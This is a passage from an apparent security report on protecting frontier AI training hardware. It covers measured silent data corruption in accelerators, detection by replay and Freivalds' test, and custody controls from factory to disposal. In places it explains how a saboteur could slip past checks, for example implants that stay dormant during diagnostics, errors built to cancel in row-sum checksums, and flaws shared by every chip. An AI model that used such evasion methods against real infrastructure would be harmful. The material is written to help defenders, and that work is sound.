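ByteDance has looked for unnoticed faults using AEGIS, a monitoring system that checks calculations during training. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that AEGIS found 18 incidents on 13 faulty accelerators over 35 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one accelerator working for an hour). Only three of the 18 incidents had caused a visible failure.

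That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. Llama 3's six interruptions amount to one per 3.5 million. At ByteDance's rate, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would have an incident about every 19 hours. However, the rate depends on the chips, and it fell during the study as ByteDance removed the faulty ones.

The age at which an accelerator develops a fault does not show whether the fault is natural. Zheng and colleagues studied 23 accelerators with confirmed silent corruption. Only a quarter of the faults appeared during tests before deployment, and about 40% appeared around a year after deployment. An accelerator that starts making mistakes after working well for a year is therefore a familiar problem and not an obvious sign of tampering.

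Engineers also often spend days or weeks looking for a software cause before they consider a hardware fault, according to Zheng and colleagues. A saboteur would benefit from that delay without any extra effort. In one case at ByteDance, the loss suddenly jumped, and engineers restarted the run from the same checkpoint nine times. Some of the runs went well, while others had jumps at different steps. A software bug would usually recur at the same step, so the engineers began to suspect the hardware.

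### Whether wrong results spoil a model

Ma and colleagues were the first to measure how real faulty hardware affects language model training. A cloud provider gave them access to 15 machines it had taken out of service for silent corruption, and they paired each with a healthy one. They used a compiler that fixes the order of every instruction, so healthy machines gave bit-for-bit identical results and any difference within a pair came from a fault.

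They compared the machines at three levels. To study individual calculations, they replaced each faulty result with the healthy machine's result before continuing, so errors could not build up. To study single training steps, they copied the healthy machine's weights to the faulty one after each step. Finally, they let both machines train undisturbed.

Twelve of the 15 machines made errors in the test of individual calculations. The worst got nearly 3% of the values wrong in one type of calculation, while three machines got fewer than one in a billion wrong. The errors often came in bursts. Some values were wrong by a factor of more than 100, but over a whole training step, the error in the gradient was at most 5.1% of the gradient's size.

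When the machines trained a model from scratch, the loss was almost the same on faulty and healthy hardware, even though the weights drifted steadily apart. The researchers also trained an existing model further on six sets of questions. Most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's, and the answers differed no more than they would after shuffling the training data differently. But on one set, one machine's loss jumped suddenly near the end of training, and the resulting model got every question wrong.

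Frequent errors damage training much more than rare ones, because they leave too few steps in between for training to recover. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, deliberately caused errors while training a model with 60 million parameters. The model's loss after 1,000 steps was 4.30, both without errors and with errors in one step out of 1,000. It was 4.33 with errors in one step out of 100, 4.77 with errors in one out of ten, and 7.38 with errors in every step.

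Altenbernd and colleagues also measured the lost progress in longer runs of 10,000 steps. They introduced a fault about every 100 steps, each lasting one to five steps, so the faults affected roughly 300 steps in total. The damaged models ended up about where healthy ones had been 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier. Even silent corruption may therefore mainly delay training, though in this case the delay was severe.

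Permanent faults can do harm that is harder to see. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) simulated faults in the H100's circuits and reproduced the resulting errors in 7,664 training runs of small models. Each run used 16 accelerators, one of which was faulty. Depending on the number format, 57% to 76% of the runs ended with a model within 1% of normal quality. Faults that occurred in up to 1% of training steps had no measurable effect, but harm appeared when they occurred in 5% or more.

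The rest of the runs either crashed or ended with a worse model, some without warning. In some, the loss settled too high. In others, the loss looked normal while the weights moved away from where they should have been, and models from such runs did somewhat worse on two language tests. Runs that used 8-bit numbers had none of these quiet failures and either recovered or crashed.

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, found a similar problem when they compared different parts of the model. The errors that did the most lasting damage caused only small jumps in loss, while those that caused the largest immediate jumps tended to fade as training continued. An operator who investigates only the big jumps will therefore spend much of their effort on the less harmful faults.

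All of these experiments used models far smaller than today's best, and most were short. They also studied accidents or random errors, whereas an attacker would try to choose harmful ones. But averaging gradients across machines dilutes a small error from any one of them. A huge error survives the averaging, since 999 values of 1 and a single value of 1,000,000 average about 1,001. However, it is easy to spot, and common training software limits the size of updates. Spreading moderate errors over many machines avoids both problems, but requires many implants or a change to the chip itself.

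The attacker also can't test the sabotage beforehand, because the effect of an error depends on the rival's next model, training data and software, which are mostly secret. A state would therefore have trouble making sure that hidden hardware quietly damages a model, but it would have a better chance of wasting some of the rival's time.

### Watching for symptoms

The easiest check is to watch the loss and the size of the gradient, which every company already does. Zheng and colleagues tried this on accelerators they knew were defective, and it identified only a quarter of them.

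Many training programs also raise an alarm when a result is infinite or "not a number", the marker a computer returns for an undefined result. If simulations are a good guide, this alarm misses nearly all silent errors. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated faults in a data-center accelerator for more than three million simulator hours and found that only 1.01% of the silent errors appeared as infinite or "not a number" values.

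Altenbernd and colleagues had more success by watching for sudden changes in how much the weights move at each step. When their program detected one, it repeated the step. This kept the loss at its healthy level in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters and slowed training by only about 1%. However, they did not let the fault recur during the repeat, and an implant that was still active could spoil the second attempt too.

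### Known-answer tests

A known-answer test has a machine run a calculation whose correct result is already known and checks that the machine's result matches. Ma and colleagues report that the cloud provider tested each machine this way, using a small training run, before letting customers use it, and again whenever a customer returned it. Some of the 15 faulty machines passed at first and began to fail only after they had been training models.

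Known-answer tests detect gross faults with little effort, but they miss many subtle ones. ByteDance found that standard stress tests missed more than 60% of its defective accelerators. When Lei and colleagues ran the manufacturer's diagnostics on eight machines with confirmed faults, only two machines failed. The researchers note that the machines had already passed such tests once, so the sample was skewed toward faults that these tests miss.

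Many faults appear only with particular operations and numbers, and even then only occasionally. Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times on one faulty accelerator, and only one run went wrong. At that rate, a company would need about 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault.

Sabotage is harder to test for than a natural fault because an attacker could design an implant to stay inactive during a standard diagnostic, which looks quite different from a month of training. Passing the diagnostic is therefore decent evidence that the hardware has no natural defect, but weak evidence that a careful attacker hasn't tampered with it. The best remedy is to make the test indistinguishable from real work, most simply by using real training runs as the test.

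### Repeating steps on other machines

In a replay, the company repeats an earlier training step on another machine with the same weights and data, then compares the results. If the software is deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output, two healthy machines will produce identical results, so any difference shows that something went wrong on one of them.

Training software is not normally deterministic. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and accelerators often add numbers in whatever order they arrive. A change in the network can also alter the order. Zheng and colleagues fixed the order of calculations and messages throughout ByteDance's training software. They report that this changed the time per step by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%, so there is little reason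 not to do it.

ByteDance's system begins a replay when something looks wrong. It splits the cluster into two halves, gives both the same data, and compares short fingerprints of the results as they pass from one stage of the model to the next. It usually finds the group of machines at fault in fewer than 100 steps. Training resumes without that group, and engineers locate the defective accelerator by comparing every intermediate result. The system has dealt with 40 incidents.

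A saboteur would try not to cause any symptoms, so a company that worries about sabotage should also replay steps at random. If it replays a fraction f of all steps and k steps are corrupt, its chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ, the same formula as for inspecting a random sample of servers.

With f = 1% and k = 300, the chance of replaying at least one bad step is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. In the experiment by Altenbernd and colleagues, roughly 300 bad steps were enough to make a model lose a third of its progress. Replaying 1% of the steps, which takes about 1% more computing, would very probably have exposed them.

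Random replay is much less likely to catch rare errors. If only ten steps are corrupt, replaying 1% of all steps has a 10% chance of catching at least one, and the company would have to replay about 26% to reach 95%. Ten corrupt steps in a long run would probably do little harm, though, unless they came near the end or caused a crash.

The formula assumes that the implant can't predict which steps the company will replay, so the company should choose them only after the original results are on record. It also assumes that a replay covers the whole step, which takes as many machines as the original run of that step. Ma and colleagues suggest an arrangement that needs fewer machines, in which one spare group repeats the work of a different group at each step. If there are 1,000 groups and one of them is always wrong, the spare group has a 95% chance of catching it within about 3,000 steps.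 If the bad group is wrong only once in 100 steps, that takes about 300,000 steps, which may be longer than the whole training run.

### Freivalds' test

Most of the work in training consists of multiplying large matrices, which are tables of numbers. Freivalds' test, named after the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds, checks such a product without repeating the multiplication. Suppose an accelerator claims that the product of matrices A and B is C. The checker picks a random list of zeros and ones, r, and compares

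A(Br) with Cr.

If C is correct, A(Br) and Cr are always equal, and if C is wrong, they differ at least half the time. An error of size d in one position of C is multiplied by one entry of r. With the other entries held fixed, the error contributes nothing to the comparison if that entry is 0 and d if it is 1. The two cases give different totals, so at most one of them can make A(Br) equal Cr. Since the two cases are equally likely, each trial misses the error at most half the time, and ten independent trials all miss it at most once in 1,024.

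The test takes little computation because it multiplies each matrix by a list of numbers instead of by another matrix. For matrices with n rows and columns, the full product takes about n³ multiplications and each trial takes about 3n². With n = 8,192, ten trials take less than 0.4% as many multiplications as the product. The test's running time on an accelerator is a larger fraction of the product's, because reading the matrices from memory also takes time.

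AEGIS uses a variant of this test in which every entry of r is 1, so it compares the sum of each row. This works well against accidental faults, whose errors are unlikely to cancel out, but a saboteur could choose errors that do. If a row of the correct product is (5, 7) and the accelerator returns (6, 6), both rows add up to 12 and the test misses the error. A random r is safer because it can expose such errors. For example, (1, 0) picks out only the first number in each row, and 5 differs from 6.

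### The tolerance that rounding forces

The guarantee for Freivalds' test holds only in exact arithmetic. Accelerators usually store results in formats with few digits, such as bfloat16, which uses 16 bits per number. Between 64 and 128, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 0.5, so it stores 100.2 as 100. A(Br) and Cr will therefore differ slightly even on hardware that works correctly, and the checker should raise an alarm only when the difference exceeds a tolerance t. Errors smaller than t can pass every time, however many trials the checker runs.

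Ma and colleagues tried checks of this general type on their faulty machines, and the checks proved unreliable. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) also explains that the rounding of stored bfloat16 results swamps a checksum, and that the matrix products which dominate training run in closed vendor software that outsiders can't modify.

Lei and colleagues found a partial solution. Accelerators often add up products in a more precise 32-bit format and round to bfloat16 only at the end, so AEGIS calculates its sums before that final rounding. In tests with artificial errors, this version detected nearly all errors of a size that the bfloat16 version missed completely. The bfloat16 version matched that detection rate only when errors were about 10,000 times larger. When AEGIS finds a mismatch, it repeats the calculation and reports a fault only if the two results are not identical.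 In production it slowed training by 0.86%.

AEGIS raises its tolerance after an alarm and lowers it after a quiet period. This keeps false alarms manageable, but a company that fears sabotage by a state should also set a fixed upper limit on the tolerance, so that persistent errors can't raise it until they no longer trigger alarms.

A matrix check also covers only the multiplication. If an interposer changes the data before it reaches the accelerator, the accelerator correctly multiplies the wrong numbers and the check passes. Lei and colleagues observed no silent corruption from communication between machines, and suggest this is because the links use error-detecting codes. Ordinary error-detecting codes don't protect against sabotage, because a device that alters a message can recalculate the code to match. Authenticated encryption does, unless the attacker has the key. A full replay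 from the original data, sent over a separate route, would also reveal the change.

### When every machine has the same flaw

Comparing machines exposes a fault only if they don't all make the same mistake. That is a reasonable assumption for natural faults. Zheng and colleagues say their defective accelerators are rare and independent of each other, and acknowledge that comparing copies fails if every copy is wrong in the same way. Their system would then fall back on machines known to be good and on the manufacturer's diagnostics.

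Tampering at a factory could break this assumption on purpose. If a hostile change is part of the chip's design, every chip of that model has it. Given the same data, two such chips would produce the same wrong result, and a replay would report a perfect match. Suppose a share q of the machines available for replay has the same flaw. The chance of catching at least one of k corrupt steps is then

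1 − (1 − f(1 − q))ᵏ.

If 300 training steps are corrupt and 1% of all steps are replayed, the chance of catching at least one corrupt step is 93% when a tenth of the machines are affected, 26% when nine tenths are, and zero when all are.

Repeating a calculation on the same machine is an even weaker check, because the same tampered hardware can corrupt both attempts. Xia and colleagues do this for the calculations whose errors are hardest to see, explicitly assuming that a brief fault will not affect both attempts in the same way. Many of the comparisons in AEGIS also use results that a machine already calculates twice during normal training. These methods catch intermittent faults with little extra computation, but they would miss a hostile change that acts the same way every time.

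The replay machines should therefore differ from the main cluster in whatever an attacker might have controlled. Accelerators of the same model from another supplier, or bought earlier through another channel, can still reproduce the main cluster's results bit for bit. They help if someone altered the servers after the chips were made, but not if the tampering is in the chip design.

Accelerators from a different manufacturer would help against a hostile design, but they round differently, so the company again has to accept small differences. According to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), when Meta did complete training runs of models on both Nvidia and AMD accelerators, the training losses agreed to within 0.3%. The 300 bad steps in the experiment by Altenbernd and colleagues raised the loss of their smallest model by about 3%, so such a comparison would have caught them. But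 it would miss any change in loss below 0.3%, and training a frontier model twice is not feasible. A company could instead train small models twice, or compare individual steps with a suitable tolerance.

Freivalds' test is useful here because the checker can be much slower than the accelerator. A few ordinary processors from an independent source could check a random sample of matrix products from a large cluster. The main constraint is moving the data. Three matrices with 8,192 rows and columns take about 400 megabytes at two bytes per number, and each training step involves many products, so the company could check only a small sample. It would also need to choose r after the accelerator has delivered C, for the same reason it should choose replay steps late.

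### Telling sabotage from a defect

A company that finds a faulty accelerator will normally replace it. The faulty machines that Ma and colleagues studied were due to be repaired and returned to service. Repair and replacement are sensible responses to ordinary defects, but they could destroy the only evidence of an implant. A state whose sabotage is recorded as an ordinary fault can repeat it without fear of consequences.

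Better records would make sabotage harder to mistake for bad luck. Natural faults should be spread across suppliers roughly in proportion to the number of machines each delivered. Suppose a company finds 13 faulty accelerators, as ByteDance did, and five of them came from a supplier that delivered only 5% of the machines. If faults were equally likely in every machine, five or more of the 13 would come from that supplier about once in 3,500 cases. A bad production batch could cause the same pattern, so this would not prove sabotage, but it would be a good reason to keep the five machines and open them up.

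## Guarding equipment from the factory to the end of its service

Fault records can point to a suspicious supplier only after its machines have been running for a while. Preventing tampering depends on custody, meaning who controls a machine at each moment and whether anyone is watching them. In every confirmed state operation, the attacker had time alone with the equipment and knew who would receive it. A company therefore wants to keep periods of unwatched access rare and short, and to hide which machines are worth altering.

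### From the chip factory to scrap

Matthew Areno, an engineer at Intel, said at a 2024 workshop that the chip industry has no agreed way to divide a product's life into stages (Rekhi, Kuhn and colleagues, 2025, *Workshop on Enhancing Security of Devices and Components Across the Supply Chain*). He uses seven: concept, development, integration, manufacturing, testing, provisioning and deployment. Intel's teams had analyzed threats in such different ways that they found it hard to exchange results. Coordination is probably even worse for servers, because each one passes through many companies.

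Areno's list ends when the product goes into use, but the owner also has to guard a server through years of repairs and then disposal. The entries below are judgments about a typical purchase.

| Stage | Who could touch it unobserved | What limits them most |
|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacture | Designers, factory engineers, packaging staff | Staff screening and tamper protection at the factory; the factory often doesn't know the final customer |
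| Board and server assembly | Line workers, testers, suppliers of small parts | Guarded assembly lines; several assemblers; seals before the server leaves |
| Freight | Drivers, cargo handlers, customs officers | Vetted couriers, sealed and tracked containers, choice of route |
| Storage | Warehouse staff, night guards | Alarms, two-person access, seal checks on the way in and out |
| Installation | Electricians, plumbers, the vendor's technicians | Escorts; late choice of which unit goes where |
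| Operation | The company's own technicians | Entry controls, two-person presence, rack alarms |
| Repair | Vendor staff, repair shops, sellers of spare parts | Spares kept on site; no machine returns after outside repair |
| Disposal | Recyclers, resellers, haulers | Destruction on site |

*Supply Chain Attacks and Resiliency Mitigations* (Heinbockel, Laderman and Serrao, 2017), a MITRE report for US defense engineers, sorts a catalog of 41 types of supply-chain attack by whether the attacker inserts something, substitutes a part or modifies one. Substitutions were the most numerous and occurred mostly during production and deployment, the stages where the report concludes that defenses do the most good.

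A count of attack types doesn't measure how often each one happens or how much harm it does. The result also needs adjusting for AI hardware, because attestation already catches a counterfeit accelerator but not a substituted cable or an added chip. Still, the conclusion fits the confirmed state operations, all of which took place before delivery.

### Hiding where a machine will go

CSF Tools' *SR-5*, an online copy of a US government security control from NIST, recommends several ways to make equipment harder to target or tamper with: obscuring what a component is for, "blind or filtered buys", tamper-evident packaging, and trusted or controlled distribution. In a blind buy, the seller doesn't learn who the real customer is, usually because an intermediary places the order.

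This works for goods with many customers, such as cables, power supplies, network cards and ordinary servers. It can't work for 100,000 leading accelerators, because the seller knows every company that could place such an order. Using an intermediary also adds another party with custody of the equipment.

Late allocation works even if the seller knows the customer. The company orders identical servers for several sites and draws lots to decide which server goes where, but only after the servers have left the last place where an outsider could alter them. If a share g of the order goes to the sensitive cluster and an attacker alters k servers, the chance that at least one of them ends up there is

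1 − (1 − g)ᵏ.

Suppose 1,000 of 20,000 servers are for the sensitive cluster. One altered server has a 5% chance of going there, and the attacker would have to alter 59 to have a 95% chance of getting at least one in. Altering that many also makes discovery much more likely. If the company inspects a random 1% of the servers, its chance of picking an altered one is 1% if there is only one and 45% if there are 59.

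The most sensitive cluster is often the largest. If it takes 16,000 of the 20,000 servers, a single altered server has an 80% chance of ending up in it, so choosing servers at random hardly helps. Random selection works much better for the few machines that hold encryption keys or manage the others. A company that needs 20 of these could pick them at random from a delivery of 2,000 ordinary servers, giving each altered server a 1% chance of being chosen.

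When a factory makes a chip that many customers buy, an attacker there has to alter many chips to reach one target. An AI company that designs its own accelerators loses this protection, because chips made only for it have a known destination from the start.

Thiergart and colleagues add no requirements on keeping purchases secret, but they expect most controls from existing high-security baselines to apply as well and plan to map them in later versions. Frontier AI companies are clearly attractive targets, and NIST's *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management* (2025), the SP 800-161 guidance that Thiergart and colleagues rely on for hardware, considers secrecy about purchases particularly important for such organizations.

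### On the road and in the warehouse

NIST advises organizations to track equipment electronically in transit and in storage whenever practical, mainly to prevent someone from diverting it. It also advises them to assign their own identifier to each item when they take ownership, and to match it with the supplier's. Together, these records show who had a machine and when.

A tracker doesn't show what happened inside a container. The Soviet technicians needed about half an hour per typewriter, so an unexplained one-hour stop is long enough for tampering. A company could have two vetted couriers stay with the load, and could set the machines aside for examination after any long stop or broken seal.

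Couriers can't refuse a customs inspection, so if the country that wants the weights controls a border on the route, the only real protection is a different route. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes that the US Department of Commerce map AI supply chains, down to shipping routes and handling procedures, to find where tampering could occur. Companies can map their own routes without waiting for the department.

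Servers are easier to protect in storage than in transit, but companies are also more likely to neglect them there. Servers may sit in a warehouse for weeks because the data center has no power yet, and an intruder has far more time in a warehouse at night than at a truck stop. A company that guards its data center against a state but leaves next month's servers in a commercial warehouse has mostly shifted the risk of tampering to the warehouse.

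### Buying from several sources

Using several suppliers limits how much of a cluster one compromised supplier can affect, but it gives an attacker more suppliers to try. Suppose each supplier independently has a 2% chance of being compromised. With one supplier, there is a 2% chance of a compromise that could affect every machine. With four equal suppliers, the chance that at least one is compromised rises to about 8%, but each provides only a quarter of the machines.

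Whether using several suppliers is worthwhile depends on what the attacker wants. A thief may need only one implant in the right place, so more suppliers can increase the risk of theft. A saboteur often needs to tamper with many machines, and a company that wants to catch wrong results by comparing machines needs some from a different source. Several suppliers therefore help more against sabotage. They also help against theft when the attacker must defeat every supplier's device at once, as with the two encryption devices that the SL5 standard requires in series on each link between facilities.

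Buyers often have no choice of supplier for the most important parts. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all leading accelerators outside China, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the fast memory inside the accelerators' packages. A company can switch from Nvidia to AMD and still depend on TSMC. Buyers have more choice in server assembly, where several contractors build systems around the same accelerator, and the most in cables, power supplies and cooling parts. The difficulty with these last parts is their origin. IAPS reports that AI data centers depend on some components made in China and recommends moving those supply chains elsewhere.

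Where the market doesn't allow several suppliers, Thiergart and colleagues ask for compensating measures. They also mention the Trusted Foundry program, through which the US government buys chips from vetted manufacturers, but private companies can use it only when they work for the government. Nevo suggests a reserve of critical AI components, similar to the national oil reserve. Companies would be more likely to reject a suspicious delivery if they could draw on a reserve, because rejecting it wouldn't delay their clusters.

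### What a seal can show

A seal is meant to show that someone got in, but it doesn't keep anyone out. An adhesive label or sealed bag tears or changes color when someone tampers with it, and a metal bolt on a container door has to be cut. An electronic seal can also record when someone broke it.

Seals have a poor record against skilled people. In *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* (1997), Roger Johnston and Anthony Garcia of Los Alamos National Laboratory reported that they could defeat all 94 types of seal they studied with quick, cheap and simple methods. Many of these seals were in wide use, including for critical purposes, and the expensive ones weren't reliably better. They thought that small changes to a seal, or to how people used and checked it, would often improve it greatly.

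The study is old and was done by specialists who could practice. But a state's technicians are also specialists who can practice, so a company should not treat an intact seal as strong evidence that nobody opened a particular box.

Seals are more useful against an operation that opens many boxes. If a skilled attacker leaves a visible trace 10% of the time and opens 20 boxes, the chance of at least one trace is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. This assumes that the traces are independent and that someone looks carefully at every seal. The second assumption is probably weaker, since a worker who unloads hundreds of servers a day will soon stop looking.

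Photographs of random surface patterns can make the check stricter and less dependent on the worker. Sandia National Laboratories developed such a method for arms control, using reflective particles in clear resin. At a hacker conference in 2013, Eric Michaud and Ryan Lackey recommended doing the same for laptops with glitter nail polish over the screws. The particles settle at random, so even the person who applied them can't reproduce the pattern. The owner photographs the pattern before shipment and again on arrival, and software compares the two images.

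The company should send the first photograph by a separate route, because anyone who can replace both the seal and its photograph can get past the check. The software also has to tolerate some dirt, scratches and differences in lighting, so a good forger's copy doesn't have to match exactly. The method reveals an opening only if it disturbs the pattern and happens after the first photograph, so it can't reveal changes made to the server on the assembly line.

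Surface patterns also resolve a conflict between two other precautions, customizing equipment and concealing its buyer. NIST notes that customization makes a substitution easier to detect, but it also lets an attacker identify the customer. A random pattern lets the owner recognize every server without revealing where it will go.

### Enclosures that erase their secrets

A tamper-responding enclosure acts at the moment of intrusion. A typical design surrounds the electronics with a mesh of fine conductors, and if someone cuts or drills through the mesh, the device erases its keys. A small battery keeps the sensors running while the device is unplugged.

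Such an enclosure could make attestation sensitive to physical changes. If opening or drilling into the enclosure erases the accelerator's identity key, the accelerator can no longer sign a valid report, even if its firmware hasn't changed. The attacker can't restore the key without the manufacturer's help.

FIPS 140-3, the US standard for devices that hold cryptographic keys, has four levels of physical security that are useful for comparison.

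| FIPS 140-3 level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts; no protection against tampering |
| 2 | An opaque case that shows visible signs of tampering, for example through seals or coatings, or has pick-resistant locks |
| 3 | A strong case or hard coating; devices with removable covers erase unprotected secrets when someone opens them; vents must not allow undetected probing |
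| 4 | An envelope that detects penetration from any direction and erases unprotected secrets at once; active protection against abnormal temperature and voltage |

Thiergart and colleagues require at least FIPS Level 3 for the encryption devices between facilities, but they don't set a level for the tamper protection they want in accelerators. Even good enclosures aren't enough on their own, since RAND gives an OC5 attacker roughly even odds of success.

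Heat is the main obstacle to building a tamper-detecting enclosure around an accelerator. A device that stores keys uses little power, so its maker can wrap it in mesh and fill the gaps with resin. A single H100 can use 700 watts, and newer accelerators use more. That heat has to escape through the same surface that the mesh should cover. Liquid cooling makes the problem somewhat easier, because a metal plate and two pipes can replace the air vents, but the designer still has to protect the places where the pipes and the many high-speed connections pass through the enclosure.

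Size and servicing also cause problems. Larger enclosures have more seams, and technicians regularly need to open servers to replace parts. An enclosure that responds to repairs as it does to attacks would erase its keys each time. Even if each enclosure raised only one false alarm every ten years, a cluster with 100,000 enclosures would have about 27 a day, and staff would soon regard a dead accelerator with erased keys as routine.

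The most practical place for such protection is probably the accelerator package, which contains both the cores and the memory. Technicians replace a package instead of repairing it, so nobody has a legitimate reason to open one. The circuit board around it would still be exposed, so encryption would have to protect the board's connections. Thiergart and colleagues also require shielded racks for machines that process protected models, mainly to contain radio signals. A company could put alarms on the rack doors, which would be much cheaper than putting a mesh around every server.

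### Rooms built like those for classified work

Once a server has arrived, the SL5 standard protects it with the ICD 705 rules for classified rooms. Thiergart and colleagues divide a facility into Red Zones, where people may process or store protected information, and Black Zones, which have no network path to that information. Every machine on the protected network, and every place from which someone can use that network, must be in a Red Zone.

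The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form a continuous barrier. Windows are allowed only where safety codes require them, and the openings for power, ventilation and fire suppression must not create a way in. People enter and leave through a vestibule with two interlocking doors. The vestibule requires more than one proof of identity and has sensors to detect tailgating, which means following an authorized person through.

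Sensors cover the entrances, and motion detectors cover the space inside. Guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if the protected material is locked in approved containers, and within five minutes if it is in the open. Operators cannot lock a running cluster in a container, so the five-minute limit presumably applies. An intruder would need more time than that to install a typewriter implant or a memory interposer.

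That comparison only helps against burglars, because an authorized technician doesn't set off the alarm, so the standard requires at least two authorized people to be present at all times. Only staff with the highest of the company's five sensitivity levels, SenL-5, may enter without an escort. Everyone else, including vendors and employees one level below, needs a continuous SenL-5 escort, and everything they do must be logged.

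An escort is useful only if they understand what they are watching. A guard who sees a technician replace a network card can't tell whether it is the right card. NIST suggests that each authorization state exactly what a person may do, such as look, alter, insert, connect or remove. Even a non-specialist escort can then notice if a technician authorized to swap a drive also opens the power supply.

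Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether a Weight Enclave needs its own rack, room or building, or how to separate the power, cooling and fire suppression that several Red Zones share. Both questions affect custody, because each shared system brings in maintenance staff who have no other reason to be near protected machines.

### Doubts about vetting and self-certification

All of these rules depend on the people with the highest access. A company can't grant them government clearances. RAND explains that applicants must need classified information for their official duties, and a government agency has to sponsor them.

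Thiergart and colleagues propose a private substitute. Staff would fill out a disclosure form modeled on the government's SF-86 questionnaire, and the company would check it against sources private firms may lawfully use. For the two highest levels, it would also interview the applicant and references. It would repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. SenL-5 staff would also accept restrictions on what they do after leaving.

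This is a serious program, but it can't draw on what intelligence agencies know. If an agency has information that an applicant once met a foreign intelligence officer, the company has no way to find out. Privacy law also limits how closely an employer may monitor its staff, and Thiergart and colleagues name California and Illinois as places where this could be a problem. They are unsure whether private vetting can be good enough for SL5 without government help. Nevo thinks the law may have to change, and cites the rules for nuclear power plants as a precedent.

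Government vetting would help, but it isn't a guarantee either, as the case of Ana Montes showed. This is a reason to rely on vetting less, by allowing fewer people near the machines and never leaving anyone alone with them.

Self-certification is a separate weakness. Under the SL5 standard, the company's chief security officer or site security manager decides whether a facility meets the requirements. Their employer loses money every day a finished cluster stands idle, so they will be under pressure to approve it. Thiergart and colleagues list it as an open question whether this approval provides meaningful assurance. An assessor who doesn't report to the company would be better, provided the escort rules also apply to them.

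Realistic tests would show more about security than a certificate would. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises in which US agencies attack important AI systems using methods such as physical intrusion and insider credentials. A company could run a modest version by adding harmless extra parts to a few of its own servers before delivery and seeing whether anyone notices. Some practical experience may come soon from the SL5 team, which is prototyping mock SL5 data centers with frontier AI companies, according to MATS, an AI safety research program.

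### Repairs and construction at a gigawatt site

The largest new sites make all of these rules harder to follow. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack from 2024, holds 72 accelerators and uses about 120 kilowatts. If cooling and other overhead add a fifth to that, one gigawatt can power about 7,000 racks, or 500,000 accelerators. At the same rate of interruptions per accelerator as Meta's Llama 3 training run, such a site would have around 270 interruptions a day.

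Many interruptions need only a restart. If one in five requires someone to open or replace a machine, staff would make 54 visits a day. At two people and one hour per visit, the work would take about 14 people on eight-hour shifts. Escorting repairs is therefore feasible, but covering nights, weekends and holidays might require 30 people with the highest access, all of whom the company would have to trust.

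Suppose again that each person has a 2% chance of working for an attacker. Among 30 people, the chance that at least one does is about 45%, but the chance that at least two do is only about 12%. The two-person rule therefore removes much of the risk, but not all of it, because any two disloyal people will eventually work together. If 54 pairs are chosen at random each day, a particular pair out of the 435 possible would come up about every eight days. If people can choose their own partners, the two can work together on the first day. Someone elsewhere should therefore review video of repairs, and the company should choose both the team and the replacement part at random.

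Spare parts need at least as much care as new servers. An urgent replacement addressed to a known cluster is an attractive target for interception because it is a single item with an obvious destination and a customer in a hurry. NIST recommends buying spares from the original manufacturer if possible, then from authorized distributors, then authorized resellers, and keeping a stock of critical parts. If the company buys that stock in bulk along with the servers, late allocation helps protect the spares too.

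NIST also warns that diagnostic tools have their own supply chain, and that someone could alter them while they are outside the owner's control. A technician's laptop should therefore stay on site. Servers sent out for repair carry the same risk, and the safest policy is never to return them to the cluster.

Liquid cooling brings more people and equipment close to the machines. Its pumps, pipes, valves and electronic controllers need maintenance, often by specialists from outside firms. A company can place the pumps and controllers outside the Red Zone so that these specialists rarely have to enter, but they still need an escort when they work on the last connections to each rack.

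Construction is harder to supervise because it can involve thousands of workers, far too many to vet at the highest level. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union hid listening devices in the structure of a new American embassy building in Moscow. Soviet workers had cast the building's concrete parts without American supervision. The United States eventually replaced the top floors using American workers and materials. An AI company can reduce this risk by buying building materials from ordinary stock without giving its name, searching walls and ducts before they are sealed, and keeping servers out until the crews have left.

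Fast construction makes that last precaution harder, because companies often install the first servers while crews are still building the next hall. IAPS reports that American AI data center operators spent 40% more on physical assets in 2024 than in 2022. It expects energy shortages and slow permits to push many sites outside the West, where they would be more exposed. It also points out that security is cheaper to build in than to add later, which applies to a wall between a finished hall and a construction site.

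### The last people to touch it

Disposal gets the least attention. Thiergart and colleagues specify nothing on it so far, and NIST says little more than that security staff can help establish suitable procedures. NIST gives fuller advice on erasing data, but only for storage media. No one would list a memory chip hidden in a power supply as storage media, so any data on it would leave with the discarded equipment, bypassing every limit on outgoing data.

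A cautious company would therefore let nothing that has been inside a Weight Enclave, including cables and power supplies, leave the site without being destroyed first. Accelerators can have considerable resale value, so managers will be tempted to make exceptions. The same rule should cover faulty parts that a vendor wants back under warranty. Before destroying retired parts, the company should take some of them completely apart to check for tampering, since they no longer need to work.

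## Inspecting servers for added or altered parts

Guards, escorts and seals give an attacker fewer chances to alter a server, but they can't show whether someone altered it earlier, for example on the assembly line. Inspectors have to examine the server to find that out. They can take retired equipment completely apart, but they have to leave a new server in working order.

A sound inspection has five steps:

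1. Get the design files from the maker and at least one reference sample, a unit that the inspectors believe to be untampered.
2. Choose the servers by lot after delivery, so that the supplier can't prepare them. Add any server with warning signs. The NIST control that Thiergart and colleagues build on gives the examples of changes in packaging, specifications, factory location or seller.
3. Examine the servers at the site where they will run, starting with the quickest methods. Another journey would give an attacker another chance.
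4. Explain every difference from the design files or the reference sample, and keep the server out of the cluster until someone has done so.
5. Reseal the server, photograph the seal, and store all measurements for the next inspection.

### Design files and reference samples

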